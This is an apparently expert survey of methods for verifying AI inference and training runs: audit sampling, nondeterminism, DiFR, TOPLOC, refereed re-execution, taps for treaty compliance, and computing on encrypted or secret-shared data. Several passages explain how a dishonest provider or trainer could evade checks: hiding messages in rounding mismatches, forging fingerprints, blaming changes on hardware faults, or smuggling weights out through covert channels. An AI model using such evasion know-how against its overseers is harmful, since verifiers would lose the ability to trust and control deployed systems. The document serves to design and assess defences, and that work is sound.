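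The sampling formula assumes that the sample is random, the records are complete and the comparison is reliable. If the provider can recognise an audit, it can behave well only during audits. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme for commercial services, the auditor therefore sends its requests like any other user and asks for evidence only after receiving the reply. Incomplete records are harder to deal with, because no sample from a log can reveal work that the provider left out of it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of a server processing secret requests alongside the reported ones.

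An unreliable comparison can miss false replies and flag honest ones. If it detects a false reply only half the time, the 300 checks in the example succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 95. False alarms are worse, because if the comparison wrongly flags 1 percent of honest replies, a completely honest provider has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The verifier then can't act on a single mismatch, and has to judge whether there are more mismatches than false alarms would explain.

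### Why the same model gives different numbers

Nondeterminism arises because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

1. If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
2. If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

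AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add up thousands of numbers for each entry in a matrix product. To save time, a GPU splits the sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. Where it splits the sum depends on the shape of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the server is processing together (the batch size). The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

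Usually the model's top choice stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model that always chose its top-ranked token, and got 80 different replies.

A verifier who demanded an exact match, or who compared hashes, would therefore reject honest providers. But if the verifier ignored small mismatches, a provider could hide messages in them, or alter the software and blame the mismatches on rounding.

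### Forcing identical results

One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, and Cankaya estimates that they reduce throughput by about 20 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that similar routines in its V4 models add minimal overhead. Thinking Machines Lab's routines guarantee the same result only on the same type of GPU. RepOps, a library that Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verde*, fixes the order across different types of GPU. It slows large matrix products by less than 30 percent, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by about 60 percent on an A100.

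Cankaya proposes leaving the software alone and recording the conditions under which it ran. He tested unmodified versions of two common inference programs on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs. The exception was a routine for some integer-compressed models, in which the GPU adds partial sums in whatever order they finish. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the provider has to log only one extra integer per forward pass.

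The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. He tested it mostly on single layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, and on one complete forward pass. The program has to copy the exact order of operations in the provider's software, so a company with proprietary inference code would have to disclose it. This would be easier to arrange under an inspection agreement than for ordinary customers. Where it works, a re-run detects any change to the weights, precision or software that alters even one bit of the recorded results.

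### Accepting a tolerance

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", lets the provider and verifier use different hardware and measures how far apart their results are. Many inference programs choose each token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can regenerate it. For each token in the reply, the verifier computes

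gap = highest total − total of the token that the provider reported

where a token's total is its score plus the temperature, a setting for how random the replies are, times the noise. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.30 for "cat", 5.25 for "dog" and 3.10 for "fish". If the provider reported "dog", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it reported "fish", the gap is 2.20, which rounding seldom could. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the results over many tokens, and flags the batch if the average is above a threshold set from honest runs.

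The provider does no extra computation, but it has to share its seeds and its procedure for choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, using deliberate faults. The table shows results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from two types of GPU. The scores include only thresholds that flag less than 1 percent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

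| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut from 16 to 4 bits | Stored values for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline score for 4-bit weights is above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but it is calculated without a limit on false alarms. With the limit, the score is 0.977. The method needs many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time.

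The small change in temperature went undetected even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider. Averaging can also hide rare changes. In another test, the program ignored the model's scores 1 percent of the time and picked at random between its top two tokens. The usual average missed this on the Qwen model, while a statistic that kept only the largest gaps detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens. A verifier therefore has to run several statistics and guess what kind of cheating to expect. The deliberate faults also didn't include swapping in a fine-tuned model, which is the substitution that matters most if someone alters a model after its safety tests.

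Setting the tolerance takes some judgement. For the Qwen model, honest runs with a different inference program diverged about as much as the runs with 8-bit stored values, and the researchers left these honest runs out of the main comparison. They had the same difficulty when they tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two services scored close to what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of these used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference.

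### Fingerprints of internal values

A verifier needs far fewer tokens if the provider also records some of the model's internal values. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, according to Wang and colleagues. Activation-DiFR, a variant of DiFR, instead compresses the values by multiplying them by a random matrix that both parties know. On the Qwen model it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with four tokens. For the harder task of detecting 8-bit stored values across different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach a score of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. Activation-DiFR's developers made this comparison.

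These fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write a reply with any model, run the right model over the finished text, and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would have no financial motive to do this, since it would still have to run the expensive model. But they estimate that processing finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating it, so the provider might still save some money. And the cost would hardly deter someone who wants to serve a dangerous model rather than a cheap one. Token-DiFR, the version that compares tokens, does not have this gap because it checks how the provider chose each token.

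### Opening one random path

The lightweight proofs that Anchuri and colleagues published in March 2026 let the verifier check a small part of a run instead of re-running the model. The provider commits to the weights in advance and to all the intermediate values of each run. The verifier picks a random value in the output layer and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the values in the layer before. It then picks one of those earlier values at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. Checking scattered values instead would often miss the substitution of a related model, because the two models can be nearly identical in their early layers.

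On Llama-2-7B, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof took 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same machine. The lightweight proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and its guarantee is much weaker. The researchers expect it to catch a provider that runs a noticeably different model and records that run honestly, but it may miss a substitute whose outputs are very close to the original's.

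A provider that forges its records could change a single value in a layer of N values. A random path would pass through that value with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 values, a 95 percent chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths, or about 42 gigabytes of proofs if each path needed its own.

The experiments provide little evidence about error rates. For Llama, the researchers measured how far the intermediate values of a substitute or forged run were from those of an honest one. The distance never fell below 0.37 in about 3.5 million paths from one kind of forgery, but it fell as low as 0.031 for another kind. The verifier has no honest run to compare with, so these distances are only indirect evidence of what the check would catch. In tests on a tiny three-layer network, the share of forgeries that passed at every layer rose from zero to 73 percent when the tolerance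 was loosened from 0.0001 to 0.1.

### Letting two providers check each other

A client who can't run the model can send the same request to two providers and accept the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee has to find out which one is wrong. Cryptographers have known since the early 2010s how to do this without repeating the whole computation. Both providers started from the same input, so their results must first differ at some step. Each provider commits to its full list of intermediate results, and the referee compares the middle entries. If these match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the first difference until one step is left, then computes that step itself. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

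In Verde, the referee compares hashes to find the first disputed operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Using two providers at least doubles the computation, and with RepOps the total stays below ten times what would be needed without verification. If the two providers' results for the same reply differ by even one bit, a dispute follows, so honest providers must produce identical results to avoid constant disputes.

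The guarantee also requires at least one honest provider. If both give the same false answer, there is no dispute. If both are dishonest but give different answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. Two data centres controlled by the same company would offer little protection.

Paid checkers may also be tempted to report that everything matches without doing the work, since it usually does. In VeriLLM, checkers have to commit to their own intermediate values and reveal a random sample of them, and they lose a deposit if these contradict their verdict. Disputes also take time. Chan and colleagues say the period for challenging a result is typically seven days in blockchain versions of the method, which would be too long for live use but acceptable for many audits.

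### Closed models

Exact re-runs, DiFR, TOPLOC and refereed re-execution all require whoever repeats the work to have the model's weights. This requirement is easy to meet for open-weight models. A company can also check its own servers this way, which could reveal tampering by insiders. But outsiders can't check a closed model unless the developer gives a copy to someone they trust. In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the verifier holds only a commitment to the weights, but every proof reveals some of them. They suggest hiding the revealed weights with a zero-knowledge proof that covers only the chosen path, which should take much less work than proving the whole run.

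Outsiders can also statistically compare a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Such tests don't require the provider's cooperation, but they still require reference replies from the genuine model, and they are less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues note that one such test could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

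*IMMACULATE* combines sampling with proofs. For each randomly chosen request, the provider has to prove how far its reply departs from what the claimed full-precision model would give. The auditor looks for a pattern in these differences over many requests, so the provider doesn't have to reproduce its results bit for bit. The provider still needs a prover that can handle the model, but only has to run it on the audited requests.

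## Verifying training runs for regulators and treaties

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A US executive order used the same kind of threshold, set at 10²⁶, until it was revoked in January 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own totals. Regulators can't check such a total by re-running a model's replies or by proving cryptographically that the model produced them, because the finished weights don't show how much computation was used to train them.

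A treaty between rival states would face the same problem with higher stakes. Peigné and colleagues argue that a way to check compliance has to exist before negotiations begin. They contrast the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which provide for inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any means of verification.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, a verifier has to check that a developer trained its models as it says and that the models pass the required tests. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to check that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work and that nobody is hiding another data centre. Cryptographic proofs mostly help with declared computing.

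### The cost of proving every update

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text in a forward pass, a backward pass computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, and an optimiser updates the weights. Each multiplication of data by weights in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a proof of one step has to cover roughly three times as much multiplication as a proof of a forward pass. A large run may have 100,000 steps.

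Researchers have therefore proved complete training steps only for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the proving times reported for earlier systems. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Another system took 100 hours to prove that the training of a 41,000-parameter classifier had met a stated privacy guarantee.

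VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues presented in 2026, reaches 13 billion parameters by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which is easier to prove than full training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. According to Peigné and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step on a small batch. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take about three days, which an auditor might tolerate. Pre-training, the main run that builds a model from scratch, updates every weight, uses much larger batches and lasts for many more steps.

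In July 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of full training runs would have an overhead of about 500,000 times, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. Provers for single forward passes have become much faster since then. But even at FlashProve's overhead of 72 times for forward passes, proving the whole $100 million run would cost about $7 billion.

### Committing to the run and proving a sample

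Peigné and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by having the trainer prove only small parts of the run, which the auditor picks at random after the trainer can no longer change its records. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification, which stays private, describes one training step in full, including the layers, number formats, order of additions and messages between machines.

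The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one complete step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Only this first proof connects the specification to the software and machines the trainer actually uses.

During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the results as a chain of hashes. For the dense model Llama 3.1 405B, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step.

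A dishonest trainer could still invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. The design therefore includes a network tap on the links between servers. A large run spreads the work over thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results, and the trainer's records have to match the tap's hashes of this traffic. A challenge works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a step, an operation and some entries of its result. It committed to the random seed behind these choices before training began, and reveals the seed only once the trainer's chain of hashes is final.
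2. The trainer loads the stored weights for that step and repeats the computation to recover the values.
3. It proves that the inputs, the weights and the result match the hashes it published during training.
4. It proves that these inputs and weights give this result under the GPU's own rounding rules.
5. If a GPU sent the result to another server, the trainer also proves that the same value appears in the traffic that the tap hashed.

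The fourth step covers the floating-point arithmetic the GPU actually did, so the trainer doesn't need an integer version of the model. The proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding with about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. But the sumcheck shortcut for matrix products needs exact arithmetic, so it fails when the numbers have been rounded.

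The proof instead recomputes individual entries. A typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B has about 34 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 terms. Checking every entry would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations, while checking 4,605 randomly chosen entries takes about 7 billion. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. Random sampling usually misses much rarer errors.

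A limit on total computation is easier to enforce than the whole specification, because large amounts of extra computation are hard to hide on a monitored cluster. A bigger model wouldn't fit the committed weight shapes, and extra steps would show up in the tap's message count. Extra data would produce steps whose inputs aren't in the committed dataset. Seven random checks would have a better than 99 percent chance of catching a trainer that secretly doubled its data. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking for such cheating would cost $15,000 to $25,000 on a $100 million run.

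This accounting doesn't show where the starting weights came from. The commitment only fixes what they are, so a trainer could do much of the training elsewhere and present the result as a fresh start. The proposal leaves proof of the weights' origin to a later version.

### What the 2 to 10 percent estimate rests on

Peigné and colleagues expect their design to add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this cost comes from determinism, since the trainer must be able to reproduce a challenged step bit for bit. They measured the overhead of determinism on a model about 60 times smaller than the one they envision, and largely projected the rest.

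| Part of the cost | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an optimised hashing routine |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated from the size of the weights |
| Producing proofs | About 0.33% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |

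Making training deterministic added an overhead of 1.6 percent with training texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent with texts of 8,192 tokens. Most of this overhead comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Fixing the order of additions slows that pass by 23 to 82 percent. Longer texts would presumably raise the overhead further.

The test also used only one way of dividing the work among GPUs. Large runs often split individual matrix products between GPUs too, and the usual communication routine for this isn't deterministic for large messages. The deterministic alternatives lose 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. The researchers think a custom routine could avoid the loss. They also think the loss may have little effect on total training time because GPUs can compute while they communicate, but nobody has measured the effect on a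 full run.

The estimate for hashing is optimistic too. An unoptimised routine adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent. Together with the highest figure for determinism, that makes about 11.5 percent, which exceeds the researchers' own limit of single-digit overhead. The total also leaves out the price of the taps. The storage figure of 81 terabytes covers only the weights from the latest 100 steps. To let the auditor challenge any of 100,000 steps after the run, the trainer must either store a thousand times as much or regenerate old steps from saved checkpoints.

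The 0.33 percent for proofs covers 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one or more layers, but only 10 checks of complete steps. Proving a complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. In the security analysis's example, the trainer has corrupted 1 percent of the steps and the auditor samples 1,000, which leaves about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every corrupted step. But proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, more than everything else combined, and a sample of that size would still have a 99 percent chance of missing a single altered step among 100,000.

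Honest trainers will sometimes fail checks as well, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A dishonest trainer could try to pass off its changes as hardware faults. Cankaya thinks the parties to a treaty need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but the parties can't excuse every mismatch and still deter cheating.

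The researchers think a deployable proof of concept could be ready about 36 months after their June 2026 paper. This depends on proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. They call this step the riskiest part of the plan and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

The first version would cover only pre-training in a single data centre, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, training across several sites, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The researchers regard these as extensions, but much of current frontier development uses them. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model generates its own training text, so the trainer also has to prove how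 the model produced that text.

### Proving a score instead of the training

A regulator may care more about what a model can do than about how much computation went into it. Liang and colleagues describe a protocol for proving how a model scores on an auditor's tests. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a type of text or whether it refuses harmful requests, and sets the range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the tests only after this commitment, so that the trainer cannot tune the model to them, and the trainer then proves the committed model's score.

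They call this a proof of training, but it covers only forward passes on the test texts, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For a text of 512 tokens, they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model.

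These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, which the researchers ran on synthetic numbers. They interpolated some of the times from measurements at other sizes and report no complete audit of a real trained model. If the figures are accurate and the proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, proving the 13-billion-parameter model's score on 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. An auditor could probably accept this, especially since the proofs could run on many GPUs at once.

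The auditor has to show the developer the tests, which rules out classified tests and makes it risky to reuse the same ones on the developer's next model. As with other proofs over integers, the score is for an integer copy of the model. A good score also doesn't show how much computation or what data went into training, so this method can't enforce a compute threshold. It doesn't show that the developer will deploy the model it committed to, either. That would take a proof of inference or a re-run against the same commitment.

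### Chips, taps and sensors

AI chips could record their own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any approach they consider, and some of the necessary security features are already common. But verifiers would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Peigné and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and deploying custom chips for verification would take six to ten years.

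Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on chips that two rival states can both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

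He proposes network taps built largely from existing types of components. Each tap sends out only hashes of the traffic, over an optical fibre that splits so that both sides receive the same signal. The data centre's owner recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Both sides need to trust only the simple optical parts, such as the fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

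When the verifier challenges a hash, the owner feeds the underlying data into a sealed set of at least three small computer clusters inside the data centre. The owner, the verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters. The clusters re-run the work and release a verdict only if they agree. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" that would replace the sealed clusters if the proofs mature, while Peigné and colleagues make them the core of the system.

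The two proposals also place the taps differently. Peigné and colleagues need taps on the links between training servers, which carry the partial results. Cankaya prefers to tap the links that carry requests, replies and files in and out of a group of machines, because they carry far less traffic and some of it is readable text. For inference, a group can be a few hundred chips. A training run can't be divided into such groups, so the monitored group may have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps must handle the internal traffic.

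Tapping the internal traffic takes more and faster equipment. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs with eight to a server has 2,048 servers that all exchange data. Peigné and colleagues want taps that can hash at least 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, but a current Nvidia network card can hash only about 10 gigabytes per second. The auditor also has to know which bytes in the traffic correspond to which values in the model, and Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this. According to Cankaya, engineers are still testing whether passive fibre splitters work at the highest link speeds under realistic conditions.

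Verifiers could also use analog sensors, such as power meters. A verifier estimates how much electricity the declared work should use and compares it with the measured amount, while trusted computers re-run samples of the work. Baker and colleagues note that owners could add sensors to existing data centres. The method depends on predicting how efficiently a workload runs, because a developer that understated the workload's efficiency could use the spare electricity for secret work.

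| Mechanism | Lead time | Fitting to existing hardware | Main point of trust | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Six to ten years for custom chips | Only if the existing chips are secure enough | Chip designers and factories | Every AI chip |
| Taps between training servers | About three years for the complete Peigné design | Possible in principle, but unproven at full speed | The taps, their installation and the guards | Links to every training server |
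| Taps around a group of machines | Weeks or months to install, as a target | Yes, by design | Simple optical parts, physical guards and each side's own computers | Links into each group |
| Analog sensors | Sensors and methods still need development | Yes | The sensors, the efficiency model and a trusted cluster | Sensors in each data centre |

The proposals differ partly because they aim to enforce different rules. Peigné and colleagues start with limits on total computation, since laws already use them. Cankaya considers totals too coarse for a treaty, which might restrict which models a state runs and what it uses them for. He therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass. Such evidence would support many more rules but also put far more sensitive material, including customers' conversations, within reach of the inspection system.

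### Undeclared computing

Proofs and samples of declared work can't reveal a run that the developer never mentioned. If the secret run uses monitored machines, the verifier can try to account for everything the hardware could have done. Cankaya suggests comparing the machines' memory and computing capacity with what the declared work needs. The verifier could also fill all free memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it under a time limit. A machine that was using that memory for a secret run would have to fetch the data from elsewhere and would answer too slowly. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so the owner would lose some working time with every test.

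An owner doing secret work also has to get the results out of the building, and might try to send them past the taps by radio signals, sound or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the 810 gigabytes of weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years. A short written answer would take seconds, so limiting these channels works much better against smuggling out a secretly trained model than against secretly using one.

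Chips in a hidden data centre have no taps or sensors around them, so Baker and colleagues propose finding violations there through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology and could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues believe each of their six approaches could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. For now, they think a determined state could probably get around those that rely on chips, taps or sensors.

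A treaty that aimed to catch hidden training runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need to find much smaller sites than Baker and colleagues have in mind. They consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which Peigné and colleagues equate to roughly 10 million GPU-hours. Even if it took three times as many GPU-hours, about 900 H100s running for a year would reach the EU's threshold.

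Cankaya argues that the checks don't have to be perfect, because a state that wants to remain in an agreement must never be caught violating it. Several imperfect checks may deter such a state if no single trick defeats them all. The argument is persuasive for violations that take many months and involve many people. It is weaker if a single secret run could bring a decisive advantage, since a state might then accept being caught once the run was finished.

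## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared data

In Liang and colleagues' protocol for proving test scores, the developer sees the auditor's tests. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the auditor could instead encrypt its questions before sending them. The developer would run its model on them without being able to read them, and only the auditor could decrypt the answers. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) could achieve the same by splitting both sides' secrets between two machines.

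Both techniques could also let someone run a model without seeing its weights. A developer could send encrypted weights to a data centre it doesn't trust, and a thief who copied them would get nothing useful. With FHE, this takes more computation than encrypting only the user's inputs, because every multiplication in the model then involves two encrypted numbers. The fastest FHE systems avoid the extra computation by leaving the weights unencrypted on the server.

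### Noise and bootstrapping

FHE schemes hide each message behind a small random error, called noise. In a toy scheme for single bits, the secret key is an odd number, here 1,103. To encrypt a bit, its owner adds a small random even number (the noise) and a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, the owner divides by the key and checks the remainder, which is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0.

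1. The owner encrypts a 1 as 5 × 1,103 + 6 + 1 = 5,522, and another 1 as 8 × 1,103 + 10 + 1 = 8,835. The remainders are 7 and 11.
2. The server, which doesn't know the key, multiplies the two and gets 48,786,870. Dividing this by 1,103 leaves 77, which is 7 × 11. It is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, as it should.
3. The server multiplies the result by itself. The remainder should now be 77 × 77 = 5,929, but this is larger than the key, so the owner gets 5,929 − 5 × 1,103 = 414. That is even, so the result decrypts to 0, which is wrong.

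Adding two ciphertexts (encrypted messages) only adds their remainders, while multiplying them multiplies the remainders, so multiplications soon use up the room for noise. The scheme needs the noise because without it every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone with a few of them could usually work out the key from their common factors.

Most work on encrypted language models uses the CKKS scheme, which encrypts lists of decimal numbers and treats the noise added by encryption like a rounding error in the last digits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MOAI* that a CKKS ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels and loses one with each multiplication. Once no levels remain, further multiplication makes the result impossible to decrypt. A typical system has a few dozen levels, far fewer than a language model needs.

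Bootstrapping restores the levels. Craig Gentry introduced it in 2009 as part of the first FHE scheme. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure on a ciphertext that has run out of levels, while the data stays encrypted. The result is a new encryption of the same value, with noise only from the procedure. The server can repeat this as often as the computation requires. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim et al., 2025) reports bootstrapping a CKKS ciphertext on GPUs in 7.5 milliseconds, the first such result under 10 milliseconds.

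### Packing values and replacing softmax

At the usual settings, one CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in separate slots, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. But the server can't combine numbers in different slots until it rotates the list to line them up. For example, to add up 1, 2, 3 and 4, the server rotates the list by two places to get 3, 4, 1, 2 and adds this to the original, which gives 4, 6, 4, 6. It then rotates the result by one place and adds again, which gives 10 in every slot.

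Rotations are among the slowest operations, so designers try to arrange the numbers in ways that require few of them. For BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model from 2018, Zhang and colleagues put the values to be added in the same slot of different ciphertexts, so that ordinary addition could sum them. This eliminated 2,448 rotations from the softmax and normalisation steps.

Packing also uses a lot of memory, because the server has to encode the model's weights as polynomials with very large coefficients before it can multiply a ciphertext by them. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that running Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, would need 112 terabytes of memory this way, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the ordinary weights. They reduce this more than a hundredfold by using a regular pattern in the encoded values. Encrypted weights look random,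 so this saving would presumably be lost if the weights had to be hidden too.

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, but softmax needs exponentials and a division, so the server replaces these functions with polynomials that are accurate only over a limited interval. For example, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 gives 1.625 for the exponential of 0.5, close to the true 1.649, but gives 8.5 instead of 0.007 for the exponential of −5. A wider interval requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more multiplications and levels.

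*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the interval short by using a property of softmax. Squaring each fraction in the softmax of some scores, then dividing by the sum of the squares, gives the softmax of twice those scores. For example, the scores 0 and 1.1 give the fractions 0.25 and 0.75. Their squares are 0.0625 and 0.5625, and dividing by the sum gives 0.1 and 0.9, the softmax of 0 and 2.2. The server can therefore shrink the scores, approximate the exponential on the shorter interval, and repeat the squaring step until it has the softmax of the original scores. Most layers of the model need two doublings, and the last needs five.

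The polynomials raised the model's perplexity only slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79. But Fan and colleagues measured this on just eight short texts, with the polynomials running unencrypted, and their preprint leaves the perplexity of the encrypted model blank. They set the intervals from samples of ordinary text, with a 20 percent margin, and acknowledge that other inputs could fall outside those intervals. Strings designed to break a model's safeguards are unusual text, as are questions about weapons, so an auditor would need to check that a strange answer came from the model rather than from a polynomial outside its range.

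Some researchers replace softmax with a simpler function and retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues made one such system, Powerformer, more than twice as fast. This approach may suit a company that offers private document classification, but an auditor would be testing a different model from the one the developer serves.

### Multiplying secret-shared numbers

In MPC, the parties split each secret number into shares that look random on their own. Suppose an auditor and a developer each run a server and calculate modulo 97. The auditor splits its secret, 6, into 50 and 53, which add up to 103, or 6 modulo 97. It keeps 50 and sends 53 to the developer. The developer splits its own secret, 7, into 20 and 84, sends 20 to the auditor and keeps 84.

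To add the secrets, each server adds its own two shares, without sending any messages. To multiply them, the servers also need shares of two random numbers, here 10 and 4, and of their product, 40. Neither server knows these three numbers. A trusted dealer or a preparatory protocol gives the servers their shares in advance. The auditor's server gets 30, 60 and 15, and the developer's gets 77, 41 and 25.

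1. Each server subtracts its share of 10 from its share of 6, and its share of 4 from its share of 7. The auditor's server gets 20 and 57, and the developer's gets 73 and 43.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them up, which gives 93 and 3. These are 6 − 10 and 7 − 4 modulo 97. They reveal nothing about the secrets, because neither server knows the 10 or the 4.
3. Each server computes 93 × (its share of 4) + 3 × (its share of 10) + (its share of 40). The auditor's server also adds 93 × 3. Modulo 97, the auditor's server gets 47 and the developer's gets 92.

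The new shares add up to 139, which modulo 97 is 42, the product of 6 and 7. The servers can use these shares in the next calculation without revealing 42.

A product of two large matrices also needs only one exchange, because the servers can send all the masked numbers together. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* that such linear steps add little overhead per operation, and that the non-linear steps, which are fewer, use heavier cryptography.

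### Communication rounds and network delay

Non-linear steps are hard because they usually depend on a number's size, which a single share doesn't reveal. One common method for comparing two secret numbers splits them into n pieces, compares the pieces, and merges the results in pairs. Each round of merges needs the results of the previous round, so the merging takes log₂ n rounds of messages, or four rounds for 16 pieces. Softmax involves finding the largest score, computing exponentials, adding them up and dividing, and each step also has to wait for the previous one. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) cuts the merging to a single round using a trusted execution environment, but the parties then have to trust the maker of that hardware.

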